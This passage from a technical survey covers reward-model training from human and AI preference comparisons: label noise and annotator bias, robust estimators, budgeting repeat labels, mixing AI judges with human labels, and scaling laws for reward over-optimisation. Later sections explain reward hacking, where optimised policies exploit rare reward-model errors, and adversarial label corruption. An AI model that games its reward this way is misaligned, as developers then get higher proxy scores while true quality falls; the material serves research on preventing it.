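Comparison Linear Regression learns the direction of the weights from comparisons and their length from a few scores. Xu and colleagues prove that agnostic noise, where a share ν of the comparisons can be wrong, adds a term of order ν² to the squared error. The term grows with ν² because ν limits the angle between the learned and true weights, and the squared error in scores grows with the square of that angle.

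As noted earlier, weights tilted by ε radians misorder ε/π of random pairs, so an error rate of 10% allows a tilt of 0.31 radians. If the true scores have a variance of 1, the resulting squared error is about 0.10, or ten times ν², so the constant matters. Xu and colleagues promise the active version's low query count only for target errors above 2ν². The developer can still get below the floor by buying many more direct scores, since an ordinary regression on scores doesn't use the comparisons.

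For Ranking-Regression, ν is the share of pairs that the ranking puts in the wrong order, and the added error is at most of order √ν. The square root appears, for example, when half of the responses score 0 and half score 1. Swapping the k low responses ranked closest to the boundary with the k closest high ones misplaces 2k responses and misorders k² pairs, so the number of misplaced responses grows with the square root of the number of misordered pairs. With 1% of pairs in the wrong order, about 14% of responses can end up on the wrong side of the boundary.

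The 2017 algorithm by Xu and colleagues has the same weakness. It sorts items by comparisons, then uses a few yes-or-no labels to find where in the order the answer changes. A developer might use it to separate acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. To reach a 5% classification error rate, it can tolerate only about 0.25% wrong comparisons, the square of that rate. Under the Tsybakov condition with κ = 2, the tolerance is the fourth power of that rate, or about six wrong comparisons in a million.

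Xu and colleagues also prove a lower bound for ranking-based regression. No method can avoid an added error of order

min( ν², m^(−2/(d+2)) )

where m is the number of direct scores. The second quantity is roughly the error from using scores alone, so for small ν the lower bound is of order ν². A wide gap remains between the two bounds. At ν = 1%, the upper bound is 0.1 and the lower bound is 0.0001.

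The lower-bound proof uses a judge who ranks items by their first feature alone. Xu and colleagues construct many possible reward functions, all of which rise with the first feature. The functions differ only in one corner of the feature space, which they divide into thin slices along the first feature. Within a slice, the other features affect the score, so the judge can err only when both items lie in the same slice. If the corner contains 10% of items and has ten equal slices, that is at most 0.1% of pairs. The judge gives the same ranking whichever function is true, so nothing about the other features can be learned from the ranking. It can be learned only from the scores, and the researchers make the differences between functions too small to detect from m noisy scores.

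A preference dataset could have the same problem. An annotator might judge by thoroughness and ignore accuracy when two short answers are equally thorough. The overall error rate could be tiny, but the dataset would contain no information about accuracy in short answers.

Errors without such a pattern do much less harm. In a simulation with 100 scores and 1,000 ranked items, Xu and colleagues added independent noise to the ranking. The ranking improved predictions that averaged five neighbouring items until the noise was about as large as the spread of the true scores. At that noise level, about a quarter of pairs were in the wrong order if the true scores were roughly normal. The researchers suggest fitting one model with the ranking and one without it, then keeping whichever better predicts a separate set of direct scores. They prove that, with this method, a bad ranking does little worse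 than no ranking.

### The same error rate with and without a floor

If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward gaps between paired responses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.7, they choose the worse response about 25% of the time. If the reward is also a weighted sum of 1,000 independent features, a reward model trained on 10,000 of their comparisons would misorder roughly 14% of new pairs. The error rate falls to about 5% with 100,000 comparisons and about 1.5% with a million. The errors average out because annotators are still more likely to choose the better response in every pair.

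An annotator can also be perfectly consistent but add a bonus for length to the true score. If the bonus is independent of the true score and varies as much between responses, this annotator also chooses the worse response 25% of the time. A reward model trained on these labels learns the bonus along with the true score, so it misorders 25% of pairs even with unlimited data.

Ordinary validation would make the biased dataset look better, because the model trained on it could predict nearly 100% of new labels from the same annotator, while the model trained on Bradley–Terry labels could predict at most about 75%. With more labels, both models would match their annotators more closely, but only the one trained on Bradley–Terry labels would get closer to the true reward.

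Theorems about consistent learning don't rule out this failure. For example, *Mind the Gap* (2026) proves that if annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model can represent their scores, restricting the search to rewards that model can represent adds no irreducible excess logistic loss. But those scores can include a bonus for length, and then the reward model converges to the biased scores.

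A separate error floor appears when the reward model can't represent the annotators' scores. The full bound by Pukdee and colleagues has two terms for this that don't shrink as n grows. The first is the average squared difference between the win probabilities implied by the target scores and those implied by the best scores the model can represent. The bound divides this term by the connectivity λ, so a small mismatch on the training pairs can become a large error on the test pairs. The second is the remaining squared difference in reward gaps on the test pairs. A larger reward model can reduce both terms, but it can't remove the annotators' bias.

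The rental-price experiment roughly shows how random and systematic errors combine in practice. Based on the disagreement rate given earlier, the two workers on each pair gave opposite answers about 33% of the time. Independent errors of about 21% per worker would explain this, but the workers were wrong about the real price 31.3% of the time. If shared errors account for the difference, even a very large group's majority vote would be wrong on about 18% of pairs. The split between random and shared errors is only approximate because the calculation assumes that every pair is equally hard.

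Bradley–Terry errors can even be useful. Ge and colleagues consider a dataset in which one response in every pair is better on every feature. An annotator who never errs always picks that response, whatever weights they give the features, so the developer can't learn the weights from any number of these labels. Bradley–Terry annotators sometimes pick the other response, and how often depends on the weights. If the pairs vary enough in their feature differences, the developer can infer the weights from these error rates. Without errors of this kind, the developer needs pairs that force a choice between features, such as an accurate, dull answer against a vivid, careless one. Ge and colleagues prove that a developer who can choose such pairs can learn the weights efficiently, with or without noise in the answers.

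### Estimators that resist bad labels

Several methods are designed to limit the influence of wrong labels, but each depends on an assumption about the errors. With a trimmed likelihood, the developer fits the reward model, drops the comparisons with the highest loss and refits the model to the rest. The developer has to choose how many to drop, and the method works only if the bad labels are few and are unlikely under the true reward.

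Trimming also removes honest dissent. Suppose 73 of 100 annotators prefer a rhymed poem to a loose one, and the developer drops the 10% of answers with the highest loss. This removes ten of the 27 dissenting answers and raises the estimated reward gap from 1 to about 1.5. Trimming can also backfire when annotators share a bias towards length, because the biased answers are typical and the correct ones look like outliers.

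Sparse-outlier models give every comparison its own correction to the reward gap and penalise the total size of the corrections, which makes most of them zero. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, report that one such method has a guarantee when the number of outliers grows more slowly than the dataset. A hundred bad labels among 10,000 comparisons and a thousand among a million would fit, but a constant 1% wouldn't. They also describe a corrected training objective for random flips and methods for a fixed fraction of corrupted comparisons. The guarantees for the fixed-fraction methods require the data to cover the relevant responses well.

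Shi and colleagues' own algorithm allows systematic errors but limits their total. In each of K rounds, M sources compare a response from the current policy with one from a fixed reference policy. For each source, the developer adds up the differences between its preference probabilities and the ideal ones, and the sum must be at most ω. The algorithm then has a regret, or total shortfall, of about

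√(K/M) + ω

and the researchers prove that no method can do better than the larger of the two terms, apart from constants and logarithms. With 10,000 rounds, four sources and ω = 50, the bound is about 100. A budget of 50 would cover sources that are off by five percentage points in 1,000 of the rounds. In the worst case, pooling the labels as if they were unbiased leads to a regret of order ω√K, or about 5,000. Moving from four sources to 100 reduces the first term from 50 to 10 but leaves ω unchanged, since all the sources may share the same bias.

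A permanent bias eventually exceeds any such budget. If every source is off by five points in every round, ω is 0.05K, and the guaranteed bound on the average shortfall never falls below 0.05 per round.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, consider an adversary who sees each answer and may flip up to C of them. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons that test poorly covered features, where a single false label could do the most damage. It sets the weight before seeing the label. When the goal is average reward, the regret is about

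(d/κ) · √K + (d/κ) · C

where κ is now the lowest slope of the curve that links reward gaps to win probabilities. If the developer cares only about the worst 5% of outcomes, the first term grows about 4.5 times and the second 20 times. In simulations of four kinds of attack, the weighting consistently reduced regret compared with an unweighted robust method.

The guarantee requires a linear reward, a known link function and a known upper limit on C, and it weakens as the number of features grows. With 1,000 features and a largest gap of 2, κ is about 0.1, so the penalty per round exceeds the typical range of rewards unless the adversary flips fewer than about one label in 10,000. The guarantee could be useful for a small, well-understood system under attack, but not for a preference dataset in which a tenth of the labels are wrong.

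### Does any misspecification raise the cost to d²?

Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), makes a much stronger claim. It considers d items with a smallest score gap of Δ, where γ is the largest difference between the annotators' true choice probabilities and those of the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model. Guo claims that the number of comparisons needed is of order d · log d/Δ² if γ is zero, but jumps to about d²/γ² for any γ above zero. Real annotators never fit the model exactly, so if this is true, nearly every budget based on Bradley–Terry is far too small.

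The appendix derives the first rate for finding the single best item, while the proof of the second requires the correct order of every neighbouring pair. The first rate also depends on the score gap Δ and the second on the misspecification γ, so comparing only the powers of d is misleading. Guo gives an example with 500 items and a smallest gap of 0.008, and estimates that γ is between 0.06 and 0.14 for real annotators. Ignoring constants, the first formula gives 49 million comparisons, while the second gives 39 million when γ is 0.08 and 13 million when it is 0.14. In this example, misspecification supposedly requires more comparisons than a perfect fit, but the formulas give fewer for most of the estimated range of γ.

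The second formula also falls as γ rises, which would mean that a developer needs fewer comparisons when annotators fit the model worse. That makes sense only if γ is the error the developer will accept. Comparing every pair about (log d)/γ² times, as in the proof of Guo's upper bound, would measure every win rate to within about γ.

The proof sketch for the lower bound doesn't support the jump either. It limits the information in one useful comparison to about Δ²/γ². Carrying that limit through the rest of the argument gives d²γ²/Δ² comparisons, not d²/γ², and this number rises gradually from zero as γ increases. Guo also acknowledges that, for a finite number of items, the change occurs only above a threshold of about Δ/d. The word "any" therefore applies only in the limit of infinitely many items.

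In Guo's simulations, raising γ from 0 to 0.01 did increase the number of comparisons, from 1,847 to 15,329 for 100 items and from 19,412 to 387,241 for 500 items. With the model misspecified (γ = 0.01), the number grew roughly as d² between 100 and 500 items. These results suggest that some departures from the model, though not necessarily all, greatly increase the number of comparisons needed for the simulated task.

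A d² requirement is plausible when the developer wants the win rate of every pair and can't use labels on one pair to learn about another, because there are about d²/2 pairs and each needs its own labels. A developer who wants only the closest Bradley–Terry scores can still pool information across pairs, as in the synthetic test by Pukdee and colleagues. For that developer, the main harm from misspecification is error in the pair probabilities that more labels wouldn't remove.

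## Dividing the budget between repeat labels and new pairs

A developer with a budget of 80,000 labels can put one on each of 80,000 pairs, or three on each of about 27,000. Repeat labels make the answer for each pair more reliable but leave fewer pairs to learn from.

### One label or three

Suppose annotators give the wrong answer at random 25% of the time. A majority of three is wrong if all three err or exactly two do, which has a probability of

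0.25³ + 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 = 0.156

Random flips at an error rate of η multiply the number of pairs needed by 1/(1 − 2η)². This factor is 4 for single labels with a 25% error rate and 2.12 for majority votes of three such labels, which have a 15.6% error rate. Because each vote takes three labels, majority voting multiplies the number of labels by 6.35, so it needs about 1.6 times as many as single labeling. In the earlier example, which took 20,000 comparisons with perfect annotators, single labeling takes 80,000 labels and majority voting about 127,000.

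The penalty falls to 1.33 for annotators who barely beat chance and rises to 3 for annotators who never err, so single labels are better at every error rate if new pairs are free. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) prove a similar result for classification in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, provided worker quality exceeds a threshold. Asking a third annotator only when the first two disagree gives the same majority with an average of 2.375 labels per pair, which reduces the penalty to 1.26.

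But new pairs aren't always free. If a new pair costs as much as c labels, labeling each pair once costs 4(c + 1) and taking the majority of three labels costs 2.12(c + 3). Majorities are cheaper once c exceeds about 1.25. The table shows the total cost in the same example if a label costs $1.

| Cost of a new pair | One label per pair | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $80,000 | $127,000 | $159,000 |
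| $1 | $160,000 | $169,000 | $191,000 |
| $5 | $480,000 | $339,000 | $318,000 |
| $20 | $1.68 million | $973,000 | $795,000 |

Ordinary chat data belongs near the top of the table, because users supply the prompts and a language model writes the responses cheaply. If an expert has to write each prompt, or an agent has to work for hours to produce each response, repeat labels can halve the total cost. But they only help with independent errors, not with errors that annotators share.

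### What repeat labels reveal

Repeat labels also show how disagreement is distributed across pairs, which single labels can't. Suppose that in one dataset every pair splits annotators 75 to 25, while in another annotators are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the rest. In both, 25% of single labels go against the better response. With two labels per pair, annotators agree on 62.5% of pairs in the first dataset and 75% in the second. More votes would settle every pair in the first dataset but none of the evenly split pairs in the second.

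Measuring the win rate of one pair takes many votes. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats each label as a random draw from the population's preferences. If 75% of people prefer A, the standard error of the estimated win rate is 25 percentage points with three votes, 14 with ten and 4 with a hundred. Concentrating repeat labels on a small set of test pairs therefore makes sense.

Pairs that several people judge also help to identify poor annotators. If annotators typically err on 25% of pairs, one of them will agree with the majority of three others on 67% of pairs, while someone clicking at random will agree on 50%. About 90 shared pairs are enough to tell the two apart, with a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other. Khetan and colleagues' algorithm can estimate annotators' quality even from single labels, by modelling the labels and the annotators' error rates together. But such a method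 could mistake an annotator with unusual tastes for a careless one.

Votes from different people show which pairs they disagree on, but not whether they disagree because the pair is ambiguous or because someone made a mistake. To find out, the developer has to ask the same annotators again, as in the pilot, or have an expert check the responses.

### Majority votes and soft labels

A developer who has bought several votes doesn't have to reduce them to a majority. A soft label keeps the vote share q, such as 2/3 for response A, and the loss becomes

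−q · log P − (1 − q) · log(1 − P)

where P is the reward model's probability that A wins. This is the ordinary logistic loss averaged over the votes.

In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) compare keeping every vote with majority voting, for annotators who share one linear score. If the annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, keeping all k votes on each pair divides the variance of the estimated direction of the weights by k, while majority voting divides it only by about √k. In large samples where every vote is kept, k votes on one pair are therefore as informative as single votes on k pairs, as long as the pairs still cover all the features.

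Majority votes also exaggerate reward gaps. At a true gap of 1, 73% of annotators prefer the better response. A majority of three annotators prefers it 82% of the time, which implies a gap of 1.5. A majority of nine prefers it 93% of the time, which implies a gap of 2.7. A policy trained on these exaggerated rewards will move too far from its reference model unless the developer raises β.

If annotators don't follow the assumed curve, fitting to majority votes has an advantage over fitting to all votes. Extra votes measure each pair's win rate more precisely, but they don't reduce the mismatch between that rate and the curve, which only more pairs can average out. The variance of the all-votes fit therefore stops falling as k, the number of votes per pair, grows. The variance of the majority-vote fit keeps falling as 1/√k, because the order of two responses doesn't depend on the curve's shape.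 However, in experiments on two real datasets and one semi-synthetic one, Cheng and colleagues found that majority votes led to worse calibration and more classification errors.

Soft labels require a rule for ties. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie as half a vote for each response, while *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) excludes tied annotations. If two annotators prefer A and two call a tie, the soft label for A is 75% under the first rule and 100% under the second.

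With only two or three votes, the vote share is a rough estimate, and training can fit it too closely. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) instead tested training on one randomly drawn vote per example in each pass through the data. The expected loss is the same as with soft labels. On a set of images, drawing votes worked better than soft labels when each image had few votes and equally well when it had many. A developer would have to check whether this also holds for preference data.

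### Ranking several responses at once

An annotator who ranks K responses provides K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, or six for four responses and 21 for seven. These comparisons aren't independent, because if A ranks above B and B above C, A must rank above C. Four responses have only 24 possible rankings, while six separate yes-or-no answers have 64 possible combinations.

The usual model of rankings is Plackett–Luce, which extends Bradley–Terry. The annotator picks a response as best with probability proportional to exp(r), then picks the best of the rest in the same way, and so on. Zhu and colleagues analyse two ways of fitting this model. If the developer splits the rankings into pairs, each ranking counts as one observation in the error bound. If the developer fits the complete ranking of K responses, the bound on the squared error has an extra factor of K⁴, which is 256 for four responses. They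 consider this factor loose and show that fitting the complete ranking is more accurate in large samples.

Under this model, when the K responses are nearly equal in quality, fitting the complete ranking gives as much information as 2(K − 1 − 1/2 − … − 1/K) independent comparisons. Splitting the ranking into pairs gives as much as 3K(K − 1)/(2(K + 1)).

| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth if fitted whole | Worth if split into pairs |
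|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 21 | 8.8 | 7.9 |

Splitting a ranking of four responses into six pairs loses little information, but a developer who counts the pairs as six labels overestimates the size of the dataset by two-thirds. Ranking still reduces reading, because the annotator reads four responses instead of the seven or eight needed to get the same information from separate comparisons. The saving grows with K, the number of responses ranked, but only if people can rank long lists carefully. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to rank no more than seven responses.

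### What AI labels cost and how they err

Lambert's prices, which start at $1 for a human label, apply to comparisons of whole responses. Simpler judgements cost less. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), 3,800 human labels on whether TikTok comments were hate speech cost $316, or 8.3 cents each. Nearly 26,000 labels from GPT-5.2 cost $28, or about 0.1 cents each.

A more expensive AI judge isn't necessarily better. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five models with nine methods for reducing bias. The best result, 71.0% agreement, came from Gemini 2.5 Flash at about $0.001 per judgement. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% with the same method at about $0.015. When labels are this cheap, generating responses costs more than labelling them, which *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* gives as another reason to generate few candidates per pair.

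Asking the same AI judge again corrects few errors. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts when its settings allowed randomness, so repeat calls could correct at most about eight percentage points of error. AI judges differ from people much more often than that. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of 39,716 comparisons from a chatbot arena. Part of the remaining 32% is disagreement among people, but much of it may be systematic error, which more votes don't remove, as the bound of Shi and colleagues implies.

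Correcting a judge for a suspected bias can also make it less accurate. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, human raters also gave longer summaries higher scores. Removing the effect of length from the judge's verdicts reduced the share of the best summaries it identified from 52% to 43%. A developer needs human labels to tell whether a judge's preference for length is a bias.

### How many human labels to mix in

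Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive a rule for dividing a budget between a cheap rater and an accurate one. The AI judge labels every pair, and a person also labels a random share p of them. The developer averages the AI labels and then adds a correction based on how far the human labels differ from them. This removes the judge's bias, whatever its pattern. The best share is

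p = √[ (AI cost / human cost) · E / (V − E) ]

where V is the variance of the human labels and E is the average squared difference between a human label and the AI's prediction. If E is close to V or above it, the developer should use only human labels.

Suppose an AI judge agrees with people on 68% of pairs, and human labels are evenly split between the first and second response. V is then 0.25. If the developer treats the verdicts as certain, E is 0.32, and the AI labels are useless. Replacing each verdict with a 68% probability that it matches the human label lowers E to 0.218, which makes the AI labels slightly useful. The table assumes that a human label costs 1,000 times as much as an AI label.

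| Agreement with people | Share of pairs people should label | Saving over human labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 8% | 11% |
| 80% | 4% | 33% |
| 90% | 2% | 61% |

Even with these small shares, the developer still needs most of the human labels. At 68% agreement, matching the precision of 10,000 human labels takes about 8,800 human labels, spread among 107,000 pairs with AI labels.

If an AI judge is much less reliable on some pairs than on others, people should label the unreliable pairs more often, in proportion to the square root of the judge's expected squared error. In an experiment on a chatbot arena, this rule reached a given precision with about 40% of the usual budget. However, the experiment used ten votes from a Gemini model in place of the human label, and the judge was a smaller model trained to predict Gemini's labels, so the two probably agreed more closely than an AI judge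 and a person would.

Angelopoulos and colleagues designed the rule for estimating an average, such as one model's win rate over another. Training a reward model is harder. If the reward model can represent people's true scores, the remaining noise in human labels is disagreement between individuals, which a judge can't predict from the text. In that case, a correction that assumes nothing about the judge's errors saves no human labels in large samples.

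Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, seem to promise more. They train a policy on AI labels and use human labels to correct the loss. Their bound on the lost reward is proportional to

√(v/N) + √(vν/n)

plus a term for differences between the two sets of responses. N and n are the numbers of AI and human labels, v measures the richness of the policy class, and ν is the rate at which the judge disagrees with people. The bound suggests that halving ν halves the number of human labels needed. But ν includes disagreement with individual annotators, so even a perfect judge has a ν of 17% when Bradley–Terry gaps are spread evenly up to 4.

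In their test on film reviews, the researchers flipped 40% of the labels at random and restored the correct labels on 20% of the pairs. The corrected method beat the starting model 93.3% of the time, compared with 83.9% for training on the plain mixture and 96.1% for training on correct labels throughout. The errors were random, so the test doesn't show how well the method handles a bias that annotators share. The researchers also didn't compare the method with training on the correct 20% alone.

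To save many human labels, a developer has to assume an LLM judge's bias has a simple structure. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* that the bias is a weighted sum of known features, and they estimate it together with the human reward. They also show why checking a judge on random pairs isn't enough if an algorithm will choose the pairs later. Suppose a judge overrates long answers to coding prompts and underrates long answers to other prompts by the same amount. The errors cancel on an even mix of the two, but if the algorithm selects mostly coding pairs, the reward model learns to favour long answers.

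Their method favours pairs that remain informative about human preferences after allowing for the judge's bias. For example, it gives low priority to a pair whose responses differ mainly in length if the judge may be biased towards length. On chatbot-arena data with 17 judges, the estimated loss from the resulting policy was 29.1% lower than with a similar method that ignored the bias when choosing pairs.

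### Sending doubtful pairs to people

Routing is a simpler approach, in which people label only the pairs that the AI probably got wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested it on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a set of summaries of forum posts. The procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. A reward model learns from those labels and scores the same pairs.
3. The developer sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports GPT-4o's label, and flips the labels it contradicts most strongly.
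4. People label a batch of the other doubtful pairs.
5. A new reward model learns from the human labels, each repeated several times, and from the AI labels that look safest. The cycle then starts again from step 3.

With human labels on 6% of the HH-RLHF pairs, the reward model's accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, human labels on 7% of the pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. For 100,000 pairs at Lambert's prices, human labels on 6% would cost $6,000 to $60,000, and the AI labels would add less than $1,000. Labelling all 100,000 pairs by hand would cost $100,000 to $1 million.

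The researchers also trained policies on each set of labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare them with the starting model.

| Labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o and random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o and targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing the right pairs explains only part of this gain. Five rounds on HH-RLHF brought accuracy to 87.7% when the researchers repeated the human labels and dropped doubtful AI labels, but to only 75.8% when they did neither. The accuracy figures also seem too high for ordinary annotators, since Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time. The savings may be smaller when human labels are that noisy.

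*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a guarantee on the error rate. It sends each item to a fast model, a slower reasoning model or a person, depending on how uncertain the answer is, and uses a calibration sample to set the two uncertainty cut-offs. It reduced annotation costs by 78.51% on general benchmarks.

Sending people only the pairs with doubtful labels can miss the errors that matter most. If GPT-4o always prefers the longer response, a reward model trained on its labels will learn the same preference and assign those labels high probability, so people will rarely see the affected pairs. The developer should also send people a random sample of all pairs, including those on which the judge and the reward model agree.

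## Deciding when more labels stop paying

Developers buy comparisons to improve the policy, so another batch is worth buying if it raises the policy's true reward enough to justify the price. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor guide to that gain, because training steers the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it scores highly by mistake.

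### Why true reward rises and then falls

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the developer generates N responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose the true scores of a model's responses are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that a reward model scores 999 in every 1,000 responses perfectly, but gives an enormous score to the remaining one, which is no better than average. It orders 99.9% of random pairs correctly.

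| Responses generated (N) | Chance of returning a wrongly scored response | Average true score of the returned response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

A larger search finds better responses, but it also finds rarer errors in the reward model. Eventually the errors outweigh the improvements, and the true reward falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

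Ordinary random error in the reward model doesn't make the true score fall as the policy is optimised. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) considers a reward model whose score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true scores, the policy gets 80% of the improvement that the reward model predicts, however hard the developer optimises. For the true score to fall, the errors must get worse at the extremes. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy then writes answers so long that the extra length no longer helps.

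Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound that contains both the rise and the fall. Once N is large enough, the true reward that best-of-N loses relative to a good target policy is at most a constant times

R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's responses, R is the largest possible reward, and C measures how much more often the target policy produces its responses than the reference model does. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger search is more likely to include a good response. The second grows because the search also reaches more of the reward model's errors.

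With the best choice of N, the loss is proportional to ε^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. If ε² falls as 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons, halving the loss takes about eight times as many comparisons. Huang and colleagues also give a more cautious selection rule, which spreads its choice across many high-scoring responses instead of always taking the top one. Its loss is proportional to ε, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. No method can reduce the loss further by more than a constant factor.

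### The 2022 scaling study

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall in experiments. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and measured true reward with the large one.

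Let D be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting model. The true reward closely followed

D · (a − b · D) for best-of-N
D · (a − b · log D) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are fitted constants. For best-of-N, the reward peaks when D is a/(2b). The researchers chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

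With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more data raised the true reward and reduced over-optimisation, but the coefficients a and b didn't follow a clean formula as the number of comparisons grew. Training for four passes over the same comparisons gave the same true reward as one pass, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better.

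### The square-root-log law

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a formula for the part that the 2022 study left open. Let K be the divergence budget, which is the largest average KL divergence the developer allows between the policy and its starting model. Let s be the standard deviation of true rewards. They prove that

gain in true reward ≤ s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pn)})

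where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain therefore grows like the square root of K or of log n, whichever is smaller.

The theorem assumes that each response's true reward is drawn independently from the same normal distribution. Each response is relevant to a prompt with probability p, independently of the others. The developer chooses the pairs without knowing the rewards or which prompt will come up later, and the starting model contains no information about the rewards.

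The limit from K comes from a standard inequality about KL divergence. Responses from the starting model have an average gain of zero. If the policy moves away from that model by at most K, then for every positive number t

gain ≤ K/t + t · s²/2

The right side is smallest when t is √(2K)/s, where it equals s · √(2K). Best-of-N gives a gain of about this size. Its divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, a little more than log N − 1, and the best of N normal draws is about s · √(2 log N) above the mean.

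The limit from n comes from counting responses. A set of n comparisons involves at most 2n responses, of which about 2pn are relevant to a given prompt. Since rewards are independent, the labels contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. Even a policy that knew the exact reward of every compared response could do no better than pick the best relevant one. The average of exp(t · gain) for that response is at most (1 + 2pn) · exp(t² · s²/2), because the largest of several positive numbers can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

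gain ≤ log(1 + 2pn)/t + t · s²/2

This has the same form as before, with log(1 + 2pn) in place of K, so its minimum is s · √(2 log(1 + 2pn)).

Both limits hold for perfect labels and for Bradley–Terry labels. Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to these limits by taking about √(2n) responses, comparing every pair once, and choosing the relevant response that wins most often. When K and n are large, the gain is about s · √(2 · min{K, log(p√n)}). For a fixed p, this is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit, because log √n is half of log n. According to the theory, K should therefore grow in proportion to log n. With ten times as many comparisons, the developer could raise K by between 1.15 and 2.3.

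The logarithm depends heavily on the assumption that rewards are independent. If the reward were a weighted sum of 1,000 features, enough comparisons would reveal the weights, and therefore the rewards of responses nobody had compared. The gain would then approach the limit set by K, and n would no longer matter. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of how well preference data generalise between prompts, but a reward model generalises by learning features, and the theorem does not include feature learning. The case for the law therefore rests mainly on how well it fits experiments.

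### Testing the law

The researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They took 1,000 prompts from a chatbot arena, had a small Qwen model write 600 responses to each, and paired the responses to make 300,000 comparisons. They then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each trained model, they found the N in best-of-N sampling, up to 8,192, that gave the highest true reward on 128 new prompts. They also tested tilting, an idealised form of reinforcement learning that weights each sampled response in proportion to the exponential of its score.

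In six of the ten settings, the label always favored the response that the large model preferred. In the other four, which covered only the two smaller reward models, the researchers drew labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them went against the large model's preference. For each setting, they then fitted four curves, each with two free constants, to the peak rewards of ten models. The table shows R², the share of the variation that each curve explains, for four of the ten settings.

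| Reward model | Labels | Method | √(log n) | log n | √n | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Perfect | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Perfect | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to n or √n, but it barely separates √(log n) from log n. Log n fits slightly better with the smallest reward model and noisy labels, while the researchers' tests favour √(log n) for the two larger models with perfect labels. The important finding for a budget is that returns diminish roughly logarithmically.

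Noise did less damage than its rate might suggest. If a third of labels were flipped at random, the developer would need about nine times as many to learn as much as from clean labels. But the curve is logarithmic, so at 300,000 comparisons, having a ninth as many useful labels lowers √(log n) by only 9%.

The experiment's design limits how far these results apply to a developer buying more labels. The researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts, so a developer who adds labels to the same prompts could see less. The researchers also used the true reward to choose N, which a developer can't do. They trained no policies and used no human labels. The curve fitted even though the rewards on the four prompts they examined weren't normally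 distributed and had a longer tail of low values than of high ones.

The law also assumes that developers choose pairs in advance. It doesn't cover online collection, which needed about a tenth as many labels in the simulation by Asghari and colleagues.

### How falling error becomes logarithmic gain

Under the earlier theorems, a reward model's squared error falls as a power of n, such as 1/n. The gain can still grow only as √(log n), because it measures how good a response the developer can find using the scores, not how accurate the scores are.

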